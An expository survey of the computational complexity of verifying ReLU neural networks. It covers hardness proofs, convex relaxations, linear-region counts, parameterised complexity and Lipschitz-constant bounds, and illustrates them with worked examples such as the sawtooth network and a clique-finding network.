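Many tools report a certified radius instead of answering "safe" or "unsafe", and a radius could be useful even if it were several times too small. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows a limit on how accurate a fast method can be when distance is measured in the sum norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln N of the true one for every network with N neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln N is about 9.2.

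The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element of a larger set. The network has one input per set, all starting at 0. Raising an input to 1 chooses that set and adds 1 to the distance. For each element, the network takes the maximum over the inputs for the sets that contain it. Its output is the minimum of these maxima, the same structure as f. The output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every element, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is close to the size of the smallest cover. Set cover is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of (1 − o(1)) times the logarithm of the number of elements.

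Weng and colleagues count each maximum as one neuron. Building the maxima and the final minimum from ReLUs takes more neurons, which lowers the constant in front of ln N. The factor still grows with the logarithm of the network's size. They also rule out running times of 2^(o(Nᶜ)) under ETH, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

The Lipschitz constant is easy to find here too. The inputs pass through a step whose output has slope 0 or 1, so 1 is a Lipschitz constant for the network. With n inputs, the network's margin at the starting point is 1/n, so a single evaluation certifies a radius of 1/n. The true radius is at least 1 − 1/n, because at least one input has to rise almost to 1. With 100 inputs, the true radius is at least 99 times the certified one.

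Weng and colleagues also developed two fast methods for computing certified radii, and these did much better on trained networks than the theorem guarantees for the worst case. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact radius, the methods were more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and their radii were two to three times too small.

Approximating a network's maximum is even harder when the allowed error is a multiplicative factor instead of a fixed amount. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for every factor, however large, even with a single hidden layer. They also analyze how the difficulty depends on the input dimension and the number of layers.

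### Activations that are not piecewise linear

The proof that verification of ReLU networks is in NP relies on linear programming, which doesn't work for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or tanh. There may be no algorithm that verifies networks with these activations exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, 2023) shows that such an algorithm exists if and only if a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski has a solution. Tarski asked for an algorithm that determines whether statements about the real numbers are true when they can use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, it is still unknown whether one exists. Wurm notes that with some activations it might even be impossible to determine which of two scores is larger at a single input, because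 a computer can only approximate the scores.

Allowing a small error brings the problem back into NP. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use a tolerance t. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within t of the forbidden region and "no" if every output is more than 2t away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons.

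One condition is that a Lipschitz constant for the activation can be computed in polynomial time on any bounded interval. This constant limits how much rounding an input can change the output, so a violating input can be written with few enough digits to be checked quickly. Verification may otherwise be undecidable for these networks. A known Lipschitz constant and a tolerance make it decidable by checking a finite grid of inputs, but the problem is still NP-hard.

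## What does non-linearity add that the Lipschitz constant does not show?

The network f that encodes a 3-SAT formula has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm. The linear function m(x) = x₁ has the same constant and is easy to minimise, but finding the maximum of f is NP-hard. Since the constants are equal, the difference in difficulty must come from the non-linearity of f.

### Why affine and convex margins are easy

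Suppose the margin is affine, m(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. On a box with centre x₀ and radius r, coordinate i can lower the margin by at most |aᵢ|r, and it does so at one end of its interval whatever the other coordinates are. The minimum is therefore

m(x₀) − r(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

which takes about n multiplications, or 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 photograph. The sum in brackets is also the smallest Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. For an affine margin, the one-evaluation test with that constant gives the exact minimum in any dimension.

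A convex margin is nearly as easy to minimise. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Any local minimum is also global, so a search that keeps going downhill can't get stuck. A ReLU network computes a convex function if all the weights after the first layer are non-negative. Minimising it is then a linear program. For each ReLU with input z, we replace the output with a variable y constrained by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Minimising the margin pushes y down to the larger of 0 and z, which is ReLU(z).

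It matters, though, whether the margin is convex or concave. Soltanalian's graph network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, and this sum is convex. Its minimum is zero, reached whenever all the inputs are equal, but finding its maximum over the box is NP-hard. A margin of the form t minus this sum is concave, so its minimum over the box is at one of the box's 2ⁿ corners.

Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, and their margins are neither convex nor concave. Fixing which ReLUs are active still reduces the problem to a linear program, as in the proof that verification is in NP. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) explains that each ReLU then contributes one linear inequality. The inputs with that activation pattern therefore form a convex polytope. But knowing the lowest margin in one polytope gives little information about the others,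 where the network follows different affine formulas, and any of them may contain a lower margin.

### A million pieces from 40 ReLUs

The tent map T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its output is between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of T, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. T(x) covers the interval from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent over that half, and it traces a second one as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Each further copy doubles the number of tents and halves their width. The resulting sawtooth goes back to *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015).

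Let S be T composed 20 times. It uses 40 ReLUs and has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear pieces, each with slope 2²⁰ or −2²⁰. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of (w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1)… on the number of pieces a ReLU network can have along a line, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the widths of its hidden layers. A network with a single hidden layer would therefore need at least 1,048,575 ReLUs to compute S.

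Now multiply the output by 2⁻²⁰ to get g(x) = 2⁻²⁰·S(x). All the pieces are still there, but the slopes are 1 and −1.

| Function on [0, 1] | Linear pieces | Smallest Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁰·x | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| S(x) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| g(x) = 2⁻²⁰·S(x) | 1,048,576 | 1 |

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function is and does not depend on how many times it bends. A grid needs five evaluations to find the minimum of g to within 0.1, the same number as for the function x.

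A small Lipschitz constant makes coarse questions easy, but it doesn't help when the answer depends on differences of a millionth. The peaks of g are only about that high (2⁻²⁰). The margin m(x) = g(x) + 2⁻²² is always positive. By the two-point formula, evaluations at neighbouring points a and b prove that m is positive between them only if b − a < m(a) + m(b). The right-hand side is at most 2.5 × 2⁻²⁰, so a proof that uses only evaluations and L = 1 needs at least 419,431 evaluations.

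The number of bends depends on where the scaling happens. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that shrinking every copy of T to half its height or less removes all but one of the bends. The output of one copy then never exceeds 1/2, so the next copy uses only its rising half, and the whole composition is a single small tent. But many bends are still possible when every step has slopes of ±1. Suppose we start with |x − 1/2|, subtract 1/4 and take the absolute value, then subtract 1/8 and take the absolute value, and so on. After 20 folds, the result is 2⁻²⁰ − g(x), the same sawtooth upside down. This construction needs very precise thresholds. The input to the last fold lies between 0 and 2⁻¹⁹, so a threshold that is off by more than a millionth falls outside that range, and the fold adds no bends.

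### The triangle relaxation

A white-box verifier doesn't have to visit all the pieces. It can replace each ReLU with a simpler convex set that contains its graph, which is called a convex relaxation. Suppose the verifier already knows that a ReLU's input z is between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The tightest convex set for this one ReLU is the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A ReLU whose input can't change sign is affine on the box and needs no relaxation. All the constraints are linear, so minimising the margin under them is a linear program. The relaxed problem allows all the values the network can produce and some it can't, so the test is sound but incomplete. The slack comes from the triangle's upper edge. With input bounds l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows an output of 1/2 at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0.

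The triangle relaxation works well on the sawtooth. For x between 0 and 1, only the second ReLU in T can switch, and the relaxation bounds its output between ReLU(x − 1/2) and x/2. The relaxed value of T(x) is then between 0 and the true T(x), so the computed range is exactly 0 to 1. The next copy of T therefore starts from an exact range, and the same reasoning applies to all 20 copies. The relaxation thus proves at once that g(x) + 2⁻²² is positive, so a large number of pieces doesn't necessarily make a network hard to verify either.

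Interval bound propagation fails here because it treats the two ReLUs in each copy as independent. It computes an output range of −2 to 2 after one copy, −6 to 4 after two, and −2,097,150 to 1,048,576 after 20.

The triangle relaxation loses the position of the teeth because it allows an output of 0 at every x. One example is the margin g(x) + |x − p|, where p is a multiple of 2⁻²⁰ inside the interval. If p is an odd multiple, g has a peak at p and the minimum margin is 2⁻²⁰. If p is an even multiple, g(p) = 0 and the minimum margin is 0. The relaxed bound is 0 in both cases, so it cannot prove that the network is safe when p is an odd multiple.

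### How slack builds up over layers

The triangle relaxation can fail to give exact bounds even for the maximum of two numbers. On the unit square, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) never exceeds 1, but at x = y = 1 the triangle allows the ReLU to output 1/2, which gives an upper bound of 3/2. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. They find this surprising because max never decreases when an input increases, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. By contrast, every convex piecewise-linear function of one input has a network with exact triangle bounds.

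The error grows when maxima feed into other maxima. Suppose a network finds the largest of 1,024 numbers between 0 and 1 in ten knockout rounds. If the computed upper bound after some round is U, each comparison in the next round has an input between −U and U, and the triangle relaxation raises the bound to 1.5·U. After ten rounds the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, although the true maximum is 1. The Lipschitz constant gives the exact bound for this network with one evaluation. The constant is 1 in the maximum norm, and the network outputs 1/2 at the centre of the box, so the upper bound is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

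*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the causes more generally. Bounding each neuron separately discards the relations between neurons in the same layer, every ReLU that can switch between active and inactive loosens the relaxation, and loose bounds in early layers enlarge the triangle relaxations in later layers.

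They also measured the effect, using more than 22 years of processor time to solve the tightest version of the triangle relaxation. One of their digit classifiers had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on attacked images. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that between 16.25% and 34.37% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so. The relaxation could only show that the figure was at most 61.59%. The solver therefore proved the network safe on at least 27% of the test images where the relaxation could not.

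The gap nearly closed for networks trained to do well under a relaxation. For one such network with the same layers, the exact figure at 0.1 was 14.45% and the relaxation gave 17.24%. At 0.3, the figures were 59.85% and 60.17%, but the network then misread 39% of the unaltered digits. How well a relaxation works depends heavily on how the network was trained, which can't be inferred from its size or Lipschitz constant.

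### Can a better relaxation close the gap?

Salman and colleagues called the limit of the triangle a "convex relaxation barrier". *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this barrier with a tighter relaxation of one neuron at a time, which uses the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Other methods relax several neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that such a method can bound the maximum of any number of inputs exactly. For two inputs, it adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives max(x, y) ≤ 1.

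But they also prove that no relaxation of this kind is exact for every network, however many neurons it handles together. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and only six ReLUs. The first two ReLUs output

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the other four compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The network's output is at least 1 at all of these pairs. A convex set that contains both spike ends also has to contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't exclude this point, so its lower bound is at most 0.

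Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. This also scales up the Lipschitz constant, but Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too. Relaxing several layers together does not help either. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, they insert enough layers that copy their input so that the layers relaxed together never include both halves of the example. Relaxing all the layers together is exact, but computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem.

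Mao and colleagues describe two ways to restore exactness. One adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, but the verifier would have to know that range already. The other splits the problem into cases in which every layer's outputs form a convex set, which is why exact verifiers use case splits. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean.

### How many regions do trained networks have?

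The sawtooth shows what 40 ReLUs can do, but it is fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, most of its pieces disappeared. They also proved that the average number of pieces along a line through a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number of pieces along a line started close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small factor of it throughout training. For three hidden layers of 32 neurons, that is roughly 96 pieces, compared with a worst-case limit of 33³ = 35,937.

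A ReLU adds a bend wherever its input crosses zero. For the input to cross many times, the network needs either steep slopes or a threshold placed precisely within a narrow range, as in the 20 folds. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random initialisation makes both unlikely and that gradient-based training has trouble learning either. So moderate slopes throughout the network tend to limit the number of bends in practice, even though a low Lipschitz constant doesn't limit it in theory.

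Training experiments support this. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to copy one-input functions with a known number of pieces. In principle, five neurons could be enough for 16 pieces, but the smallest network that succeeded reliably had 144 neurons. No network with up to 192 neurons succeeded reliably on 24 or 32 pieces.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) estimates that a network with N neurons and n inputs has, on average, no more than about Nⁿ/n! activation patterns, regardless of depth. For 96 neurons, this estimate grows from 4,608 with two inputs to about 147,000 with three and about 1.8 × 10¹¹ with eight. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so the estimate is about 2 × 10¹⁰, far below the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns. But the estimate applies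 only when there are many more neurons than inputs. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, as in a small image classifier, the proven bound is 2ᴺ.

Qi and colleagues counted the regions exactly for networks with three layers of 32 neurons, trained on random points with random labels. With two inputs, a square of width 2 contained about 1,151 regions before training. After 50,000 passes through the data, it contained 4,229 when there were 500 points to memorise, but only 41 when there were 10,000, which the network failed to memorise. With three inputs, a cube of the same width contained about 12,657 regions before training and between 6,163 and 12,209 after 100 passes. Except where the network failed to memorise the data, training changed the count by a smaller factor than adding the third input did.

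A verifier only has to deal with the linear regions that overlap its box. If k ReLUs can switch within the box, there are at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, however large the network is. Some evidence suggests that training reduces the number of regions near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports research in which this number dropped sharply late in training, while robustness increased. Still, most boxes cross some boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick found that in a network with N neurons, the typical Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, which is less than 0.008 for 192 neurons. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a box that lets each pixel change by 8/255, about 0.031, extends well beyond that distance.

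The number of linear regions is too hard to compute to be a practical measure of verification difficulty. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting them is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more, even approximate counting is hard. The count would also be a poor guide, since the triangle relaxation finds the exact range of a sawtooth with a million pieces, while six ReLUs are enough to make every layer-by-layer relaxation fail. The sawtooth's fragility is no reason for optimism about verification, because Soltanalian's networks stay hard to verify under random noise. His noise, however, was about 200 times smaller than Hanin and Rolnick's.

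## Does a low input dimension make verification easy?

The 3-SAT construction uses one input per variable, so it doesn't show whether a network with only two or five inputs can be hard to verify. Many controllers have that few inputs. If the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed, exact verification takes polynomial time, because a program can visit every linear region of the network. But the degree of the polynomial grows with both numbers, and if depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with one input.

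### Visiting every linear region

Take a ReLU network with n inputs and one hidden layer of w neurons. Each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, the set of inputs at which the value entering the neuron is zero. With two inputs the hyperplanes are lines, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces. In general, w hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most

C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)

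pieces, where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from w. For fixed n, this grows like wⁿ/n!, far more slowly than the number of conceivable on/off patterns, 2ʷ. The network is affine on each piece, so a linear program finds the lowest margin there. The lowest of these values is the exact minimum over the box.

A second hidden layer cuts each piece again. Within one piece, the input to each second-layer neuron is an affine function of x, so each neuron adds at most one hyperplane, and the layer splits the piece into at most as many parts as the first layer could split the whole space. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that works through the layers this way, keeping a list of the pieces and the affine formula for each. They count the output layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones. The list has at most about w^((ℓ−1)n) entries, and the running time is that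 number times a polynomial in the size of the network.

With w = 32 and two inputs, one hidden layer produces at most 529 regions, and three produce at most 529³, or about 148 million. For three hidden layers, the bound rises to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ with five inputs and 3.4 × 10²¹ with eight.

Actual networks tend to have far fewer regions than the theoretical limit. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) gives estimates for networks of width 128. The average number of regions rose only from about 4,400 at depth 2 to 7,100 at depth 4, while the limit rose from 6.6 × 10⁷ to 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Stargalla and colleagues list several algorithms that take advantage of this by starting in one region and moving on to its neighbours, so they spend no time on activation patterns that never occur.

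### Networks whose depth doesn't matter

For some architectures, the exponent doesn't grow with the depth. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies two-level lattice networks. These compute N affine functions, take the minimum within each of M groups of them, and output the largest of the M results. Computing the minima and maxima takes more layers as N and M grow. But the output can switch from one affine formula to another only where two of the N functions are equal, so N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes are enough to separate the regions where different formulas apply. With two inputs and N = 64, that is 2,016 hyperplanes and at most about two million regions. For a fixed input dimension n, the running time of verification is at most proportional to M · N^(2n+3) times the time for one linear program.

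Ferlez and Shoukry tested their program on random lattice networks with two inputs and N between 8 and 64. The time needed to list the regions grew polynomially, almost exactly as the number of regions did. They also checked whether networks used as controllers would keep a system inside a given set of states. All of them failed, and the program stops at the first violation, so the times for these checks are a poor guide to how long a proof of safety would take.

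Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but the lattice network can be exponentially larger. The sawtooth made from 20 tent maps has 40 ReLUs and 1,048,576 pieces, each with a different affine formula, so the lattice version needs N = 1,048,576. Ferlez and Shoukry give the same warning about deep networks in general. Their theorem bounds the running time in terms of the size of the lattice network, which may be an inefficient way to write the function.

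### Can n leave the exponent?

For one hidden layer, enumeration takes roughly wⁿ steps. A running time such as 2ⁿ · w² would also be exponential in n, but much shorter in practice. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, wⁿ is 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ · w² is about 10⁹. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies wⁿ by 1,024 and 2ⁿ · w² by only 4.

Parameterised complexity is the study of this difference. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in n if some algorithm solves it in time f(n) · poly(size), where f can be any function but the degree of the polynomial must not depend on n. Region enumeration doesn't meet this bound, because its running time has n in the exponent of w.

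There was some reason to hope for a better algorithm. Some of the same researchers had already found one for a related question, whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. It takes (n + 1)ⁿ · poly(size) steps. In 2025 they posed the corresponding question about verification as an open problem: is there a fixed-parameter algorithm that decides whether a network's output is ever positive? (If we take the margin to be minus the output, a positive output is a violation.)

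Froese and colleagues have shown that there is almost certainly no such algorithm, even for one hidden layer. Their proof starts from a graph problem called multicoloured clique. Every node of a graph has one of k colours, and we have to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Trying all the choices takes time of roughly n^k, where n is the number of nodes. If ETH holds, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than k. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques.

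### A network that looks for a clique

The network has one input per colour, so the input dimension n equals the number of colours k. Each node gets a whole number, and an input value close to that number represents choosing the node. The numbers come from a Sidon set, in which every pair of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21}.

Suppose there are three colours, with red nodes 1 and 2, green nodes 4 and 8, and blue nodes 13 and 21. The output is the sum of six functions, all between 0 and 1:

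- For each colour, a function of that input has a spike of height 1 at every node of the colour and is zero at distances of 1/8 or more from all of them.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs has a spike of height 1 at the sum for every edge between those colours. It is zero at distances of 1/4 or more from all these sums.

Three ReLUs are enough to make a spike. For example, 8·ReLU(x − a + 1/8) − 16·ReLU(x − a) + 8·ReLU(x − a − 1/8) rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = a, then falls back to 0.

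If edges join nodes 2, 4 and 21 to each other, the input (2, 4, 21) is at the top of all six spikes and the output is 6. Conversely, if the output exceeds 5 at some input, all six functions must be positive there. Each coordinate is then less than 1/8 from some node's number, so the sum of any two coordinates is less than 1/4 from the sum of their nodes' numbers. No other pair of nodes has a sum within 1/2 of that one, so the function for those two coordinates can be positive only if an edge joins their nodes. The three nodes therefore form a clique, which means that the output never exceeds 5 if the graph has no such clique.

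The same construction works for any k. The maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique of size k, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Restricting the inputs to a box that contains all the node numbers doesn't change this result, a fact that Froese and colleagues use in the conference version of the paper. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore find small cliques quickly.

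Deeper networks are harder still to verify. With more hidden layers, the k inputs can encode which k variables of a logical formula are true, and the remaining layers can evaluate the formula. Each additional layer allows one more alternation between "and" and "or", and formulas with more alternations correspond to higher classes in the sequence W[1], W[2] and so on. Each class contains the one before, and most researchers believe each is strictly larger. Deciding whether an ℓ-layer network has a positive output for some input is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the input dimension.

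For every fixed number of layers above one, ETH also rules out a running time of f(n) · size^(o(n)), where o(n) grows more slowly than n. Enumeration is therefore close to the best possible, although Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent could be, say, halved. They also rule out running times such as size^(ℓ+n), where the exponent is the sum of the depth and the dimension instead of their product.

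Simple restrictions on the weights don't help, because every ReLU in the clique network already has only a few non-zero weights, none of them very large. Froese and colleagues conclude that making verification easier would require specific assumptions that keep the number of regions small, and that it is unclear whether trained networks satisfy them.

### One input and many layers

With one input, enumeration takes polynomial time if the number of layers is fixed, but Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if depth is unlimited.

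They do this by encoding many choices in one number. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and we want to know whether it can be true with exactly ten of them set to true. A whole number with ten digits in base 100 can list the ten variables. The network extracts one digit per hidden layer, then uses the digits to evaluate the formula. The network's single input ranges over 10²⁰ whole numbers.

A one-dimensional grid needs only q = ⌈DL/(2ε)⌉ evaluations, and each takes polynomial time. If q were at most polynomial in the size of the network, with ε small enough to tell the two cases apart, the grid would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The hardness result therefore implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial in the size of the network bounds q for the hard networks.

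In the construction, the box has width D ≈ 10²⁰, and neighbouring whole numbers stand for different choices of variables. The output can therefore change by 1 over a distance of 1, so L is at least 1, and a grid with ε = 1/2 needs at least about 10²⁰ evaluations. Rescaling the input to [0, 1] wouldn't help, because shrinking D would increase L by the same factor.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with D = 1, where q is large because of L alone. The network has one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each layer. It encodes a 3-SAT formula, and its output reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not. Verification is therefore NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide and with a gap of 1/2 between the two cases.

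The input represents a truth assignment through its digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, the four assignments are encoded as 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The network is continuous, so its output can't jump from one digit to the next, but the unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps where it can change gradually. Most inputs aren't valid codes, and a separate part of the network adds a penalty for them.

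This penalty makes the network extremely steep. For a formula with ten variables and 40 clauses, one step of the penalty calculation falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of length 4⁻²⁴⁶². The other parts of the network are too flat to cancel this slope, so L is above 10¹⁴⁸². A grid would need more than 10¹⁴⁸² evaluations to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, even though it has only 1,024 assignments. Writing the weight that produces the slope takes only about 5,000 binary digits, so a network with a short description can have such a large Lipschitz constant.

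Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify. Each layer can only preserve the order of its inputs, reverse it, or map some inputs to the same value, so the output never switches between increasing and decreasing, and it has polynomially many pieces. The complexity is still unknown for widths 2 and 3 when each input can take any value between 0 and 1.

Depth can also come from applying a small network repeatedly, as when a controller runs at every time step. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues consider networks with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer, and ask whether the state ever enters a given box. If the number of steps has a limit, written in unary, the problem is NP-complete. Without a limit, no algorithm can answer the question for every network, because such networks can simulate any computer program. The simulation stores the program's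 memory in the digits of the network's state, and moving along the memory by one digit multiplies small differences by four. After 50 such moves in one direction, the factor is about 10³⁰. A modest Lipschitz constant for one step therefore doesn't guarantee a modest constant for many steps. Neural certificates avoid this growth by replacing the question about many steps with inequalities about a single step.

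### What a known constant changes

A grid gives an ε-accurate answer after qⁿ runs of the network, and each run takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the total time is roughly proportional to qⁿ · size. If q stays below a fixed limit, this has the form f(n) · poly(size), so ε-accurate verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension. Knowing L removes the network's size from the exponential part of the running time but leaves n there. This conclusion is inferred from the grid's running time and is not a theorem from Froese and colleagues.

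This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because q has no fixed limit in the clique networks. In the example with six nodes, moving all three inputs by t changes each of the six functions by at most 8t, so 48 is a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. The box from 1 to 21 has width 20, and an error bound of 1/2 is enough to distinguish a maximum of 6 from a maximum of 5. These values make q equal to 960, so the grid has 960³, or about 885 million, cells, although there are only eight ways to choose the nodes. For larger graphs, the node numbers grow roughly as the cube of the number of nodes, and q grows with them.

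The next table compares the number of grid evaluations with the maximum number of regions for networks with three hidden layers.

| n | Grid, q = 4 | Grid, q = 1,000 | Regions, w = 32 | Regions, w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |

With eight inputs, doubling the width multiplies the maximum number of regions by about 40 million. The number of grid points stays the same if q does, although each run of the network takes about four times as long. But q may change, because a wider network can have a larger Lipschitz constant.

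For q = 1,000 and w = 32, the grid has about a fourteenth as many points as the bound on regions when the network has five inputs, but almost 300 times as many when it has eight. The comparison favours the grid, because the grid uses all qⁿ points, while most networks have far fewer regions than the bound allows. If a network with two inputs has 5,000 regions, enumeration takes 5,000 linear programs, compared with a million evaluations for a grid with q = 1,000. The linear programs also give the exact minimum, whereas the grid leaves margins between 0 and ε undecided.

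Even q = 2 leaves an exponential cost in n, as the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas show.

### Images near a low-dimensional surface

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but most combinations of those values look like noise. Researchers often assume that realistic images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Froese and colleagues mention this as a reason to study networks with few inputs.

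Assuming that realistic photographs form a low-dimensional surface doesn't reduce the dimension of the usual robustness question, which covers every image in a box around a photograph. Each pixel can change independently within the box. Even if the surface has only eight dimensions, a box around a CIFAR-10 photograph extends in 3,072 directions, almost all of which lead away from the surface. Bournez and colleagues note that a robustness query is by definition about such a box. Someone who alters the image to cause an error also has no reason to stay on the surface.

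We can lower the dimension only by asking a narrower question. Suppose a function g turns eight parameters into an image, and we want to know whether the network correctly classifies every image that g can produce. The margin m(g(z)) has eight inputs, and the product of the Lipschitz constants of m and g is a Lipschitz constant for it. If that product is 10, each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1, then q = 50 and the grid has 50⁸, or about 3.9 × 10¹³, points. Limiting each parameter to a tenth of its range reduces q to 5 and the grid to 390,625 points. Image rotation is an example with a single parameter. The proof covers only images that g produces exactly, and how well these represent real photographs is an empirical question.

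A Lipschitz constant for m extends the proof slightly beyond the surface. If the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere on the surface and L = 10, then every image within a maximum-norm distance of 8/255 of the surface has a margin of at least 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19. A grid in only eight dimensions therefore covers the full 3,072-dimensional box around every image on the surface. This works only because each box would pass the one-evaluation test on its own. For images with a margin below 0.31, the test fails, and the search has to cover all of the box's dimensions.

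## How good a constant can be had, and when is one evaluation enough?

The grid, the adaptive searches and the one-evaluation test all take L as given. In practice, L must be derived from the weights, and finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard. Upper bounds are easier to compute but often far too large. Designers can instead build the network so that a small constant is known in advance, which makes a single evaluation enough for many inputs.

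### Computing the smallest constant

In a network with one hidden layer of s ReLUs, no biases, and output weights of 1, each hidden neuron has a weight vector. The network's gradient at a given input is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and its smallest Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, then for every subset of the neurons, some input activates exactly that subset. Finding the constant then means finding which of the 2ˢ subsets has the longest vector sum. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses networks of this kind to prove that the problem is NP-hard.

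Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no polynomial-time algorithm for the maximum norm or the sum norm can guarantee an answer within a factor of N^(1−c) of the smallest constant, for any c > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. According to Froese and colleagues, approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard even for networks with two hidden layers.

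Froese and colleagues also extend the exact result to every p-norm and show that a low input dimension n doesn't remove the difficulty. Even with one hidden layer, computing the constant is W[1]-hard in n, as verification is, though a randomised fixed-parameter algorithm can approximate it in that case. Convexity also makes the constant easier to compute. For networks that are convex in their input, the computation takes polynomial time in the sum norm and is fixed-parameter tractable in n in the maximum norm.

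### Multiplying the layers

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the bounds for its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most a and the next by at most b, the two together stretch them by at most ab. A ReLU never stretches distances. A weight matrix stretches maximum-norm distances by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, and Euclidean distances by at most its largest singular value.

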